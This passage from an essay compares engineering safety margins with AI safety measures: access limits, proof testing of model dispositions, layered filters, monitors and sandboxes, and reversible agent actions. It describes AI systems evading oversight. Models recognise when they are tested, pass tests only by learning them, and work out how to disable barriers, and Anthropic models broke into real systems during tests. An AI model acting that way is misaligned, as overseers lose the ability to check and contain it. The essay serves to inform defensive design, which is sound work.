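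For an AI model, limiting the load means restricting who can use it, how often they can try and what it can reach. The Code's examples include giving access only to vetted users at first and not publishing the model's parameters. Google DeepMind lists "limiting affordances", or giving the model fewer tools and permissions. A limit works like the boiler valve only if it acts on whatever causes the failure, which developers often can't measure directly. Suppose each request has a 1 in 60 chance of getting a harmful answer. With a limit of three attempts per account, a user with one account has about a 5 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, but a user with 20 accounts gets 60 attempts and a 64 percent chance.

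Limits also make agents less useful, since an agent without internet access can't do most office work. And a limit can be missing without anyone noticing, which is how Anthropic's models were able to break into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A developer who relies on a limit therefore has to test the limit as well as the model.

Engineers can also test a part above its working load, a procedure called proof testing. The American code generally requires makers to fill a new pressure vessel with water and raise the pressure to 1.3 times the maximum working pressure. The test removes the weakest vessels, though it doesn't show how much pressure the others can withstand. If a factory pulled each of the first 40-ton parts to 30 tons, about 8 percent would break. About 0.4 percent of the remaining parts would fail under their first working load, compared with 1.5 percent of untested parts.

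A proof test of a disposition would apply more pressure than developers expect in use and require the behavior to hold. This is easier than proof testing steel because all copies of a model are identical, so one set of tests covers them all, and because testing does not weaken a model whose parameters stay fixed. Anthropic has a roughly similar goal for its safeguards. It wants its own testers to be better at finding ways around them than all the participants in its bug bounty program combined.

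The objection is that testers need to know which pressures are greater than the working load. Water at 1.3 times the pressure pushes harder on every part of the vessel, whereas a longer or more insistent conversation may miss the one phrasing that makes the model fail. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. And if developers train the model on the failures they find, it may pass the next round only because it has learned the test. The Future of Life Institute's text of the Code includes a related warning that training on examples of bad behavior can make later instances harder to identify. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training.

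### Barriers and harmless failure

When a part might fail for an unknown reason, engineers add others that are unlikely to fail with it, such as the clay and rock around Sweden's copper canisters for nuclear waste. AI developers similarly use filters on requests and answers, monitors that watch what an agent does, and sandboxes, which prevent a program from reaching other systems. Anthropic's August report covers sandboxing, automatic blocking and reviews of code changes alongside the evidence on the models' alignment. In Clymer's terms, this adds an argument from control to the one from trustworthiness, so the safety case no longer depends entirely on the models' disposition.

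The barriers add less protection if they share weaknesses. Suppose a developer has three barriers, each of which misses 1 harmful action in 10. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same action 1 time in 1,000. But if none of the barriers can recognize 5 percent of harmful actions, each could still miss 1 in 10 overall, while all three together would miss about 1 in 20, fifty times as many. Measuring each barrier separately would not reveal the difference, so testers have to try the same harmful actions against all of them together.

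A monitor that is itself a model is likely to share weaknesses with the model it watches if the two were trained on similar data. A simpler barrier, such as a fixed rule that blocks all uploads, is easier to check and less likely to have the same weaknesses. A capable model might also work out how a barrier operates and act to avoid or disable it, a problem that clay and rock don't pose. The Code requires the safety margin to allow for this. Developers would need to show that the barriers hold even when the model is trying to get past them.

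The last approach is to assume that a part will fail and make the failure harmless, without needing to predict when it will happen. A lift car has clamps that grip the guide rails if it descends too fast, so a broken rope doesn't drop the passengers. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a leak stops the train.

Developers can have an AI agent work on copies of files, keep backups, delay payments for a day and ask a person before doing anything irreversible. If the agent then misbehaves, someone can usually reverse the damage. This may be the most promising of the four approaches for ordinary office work, because it depends so little on the agent's disposition. Anthropic's report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which shows developers where they can't rely on reversing the damage.

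Some harms can't be undone. For example, deleting a conversation doesn't help once the user has read instructions for making a weapon. Delays and approvals also slow agents down, which makes them less useful, and a person who approves hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also be unsafe. If it halts while moving a hospital's records, some patients may have no record in either system, so developers would have to work out a safe stopping point for each task before the agent starts.
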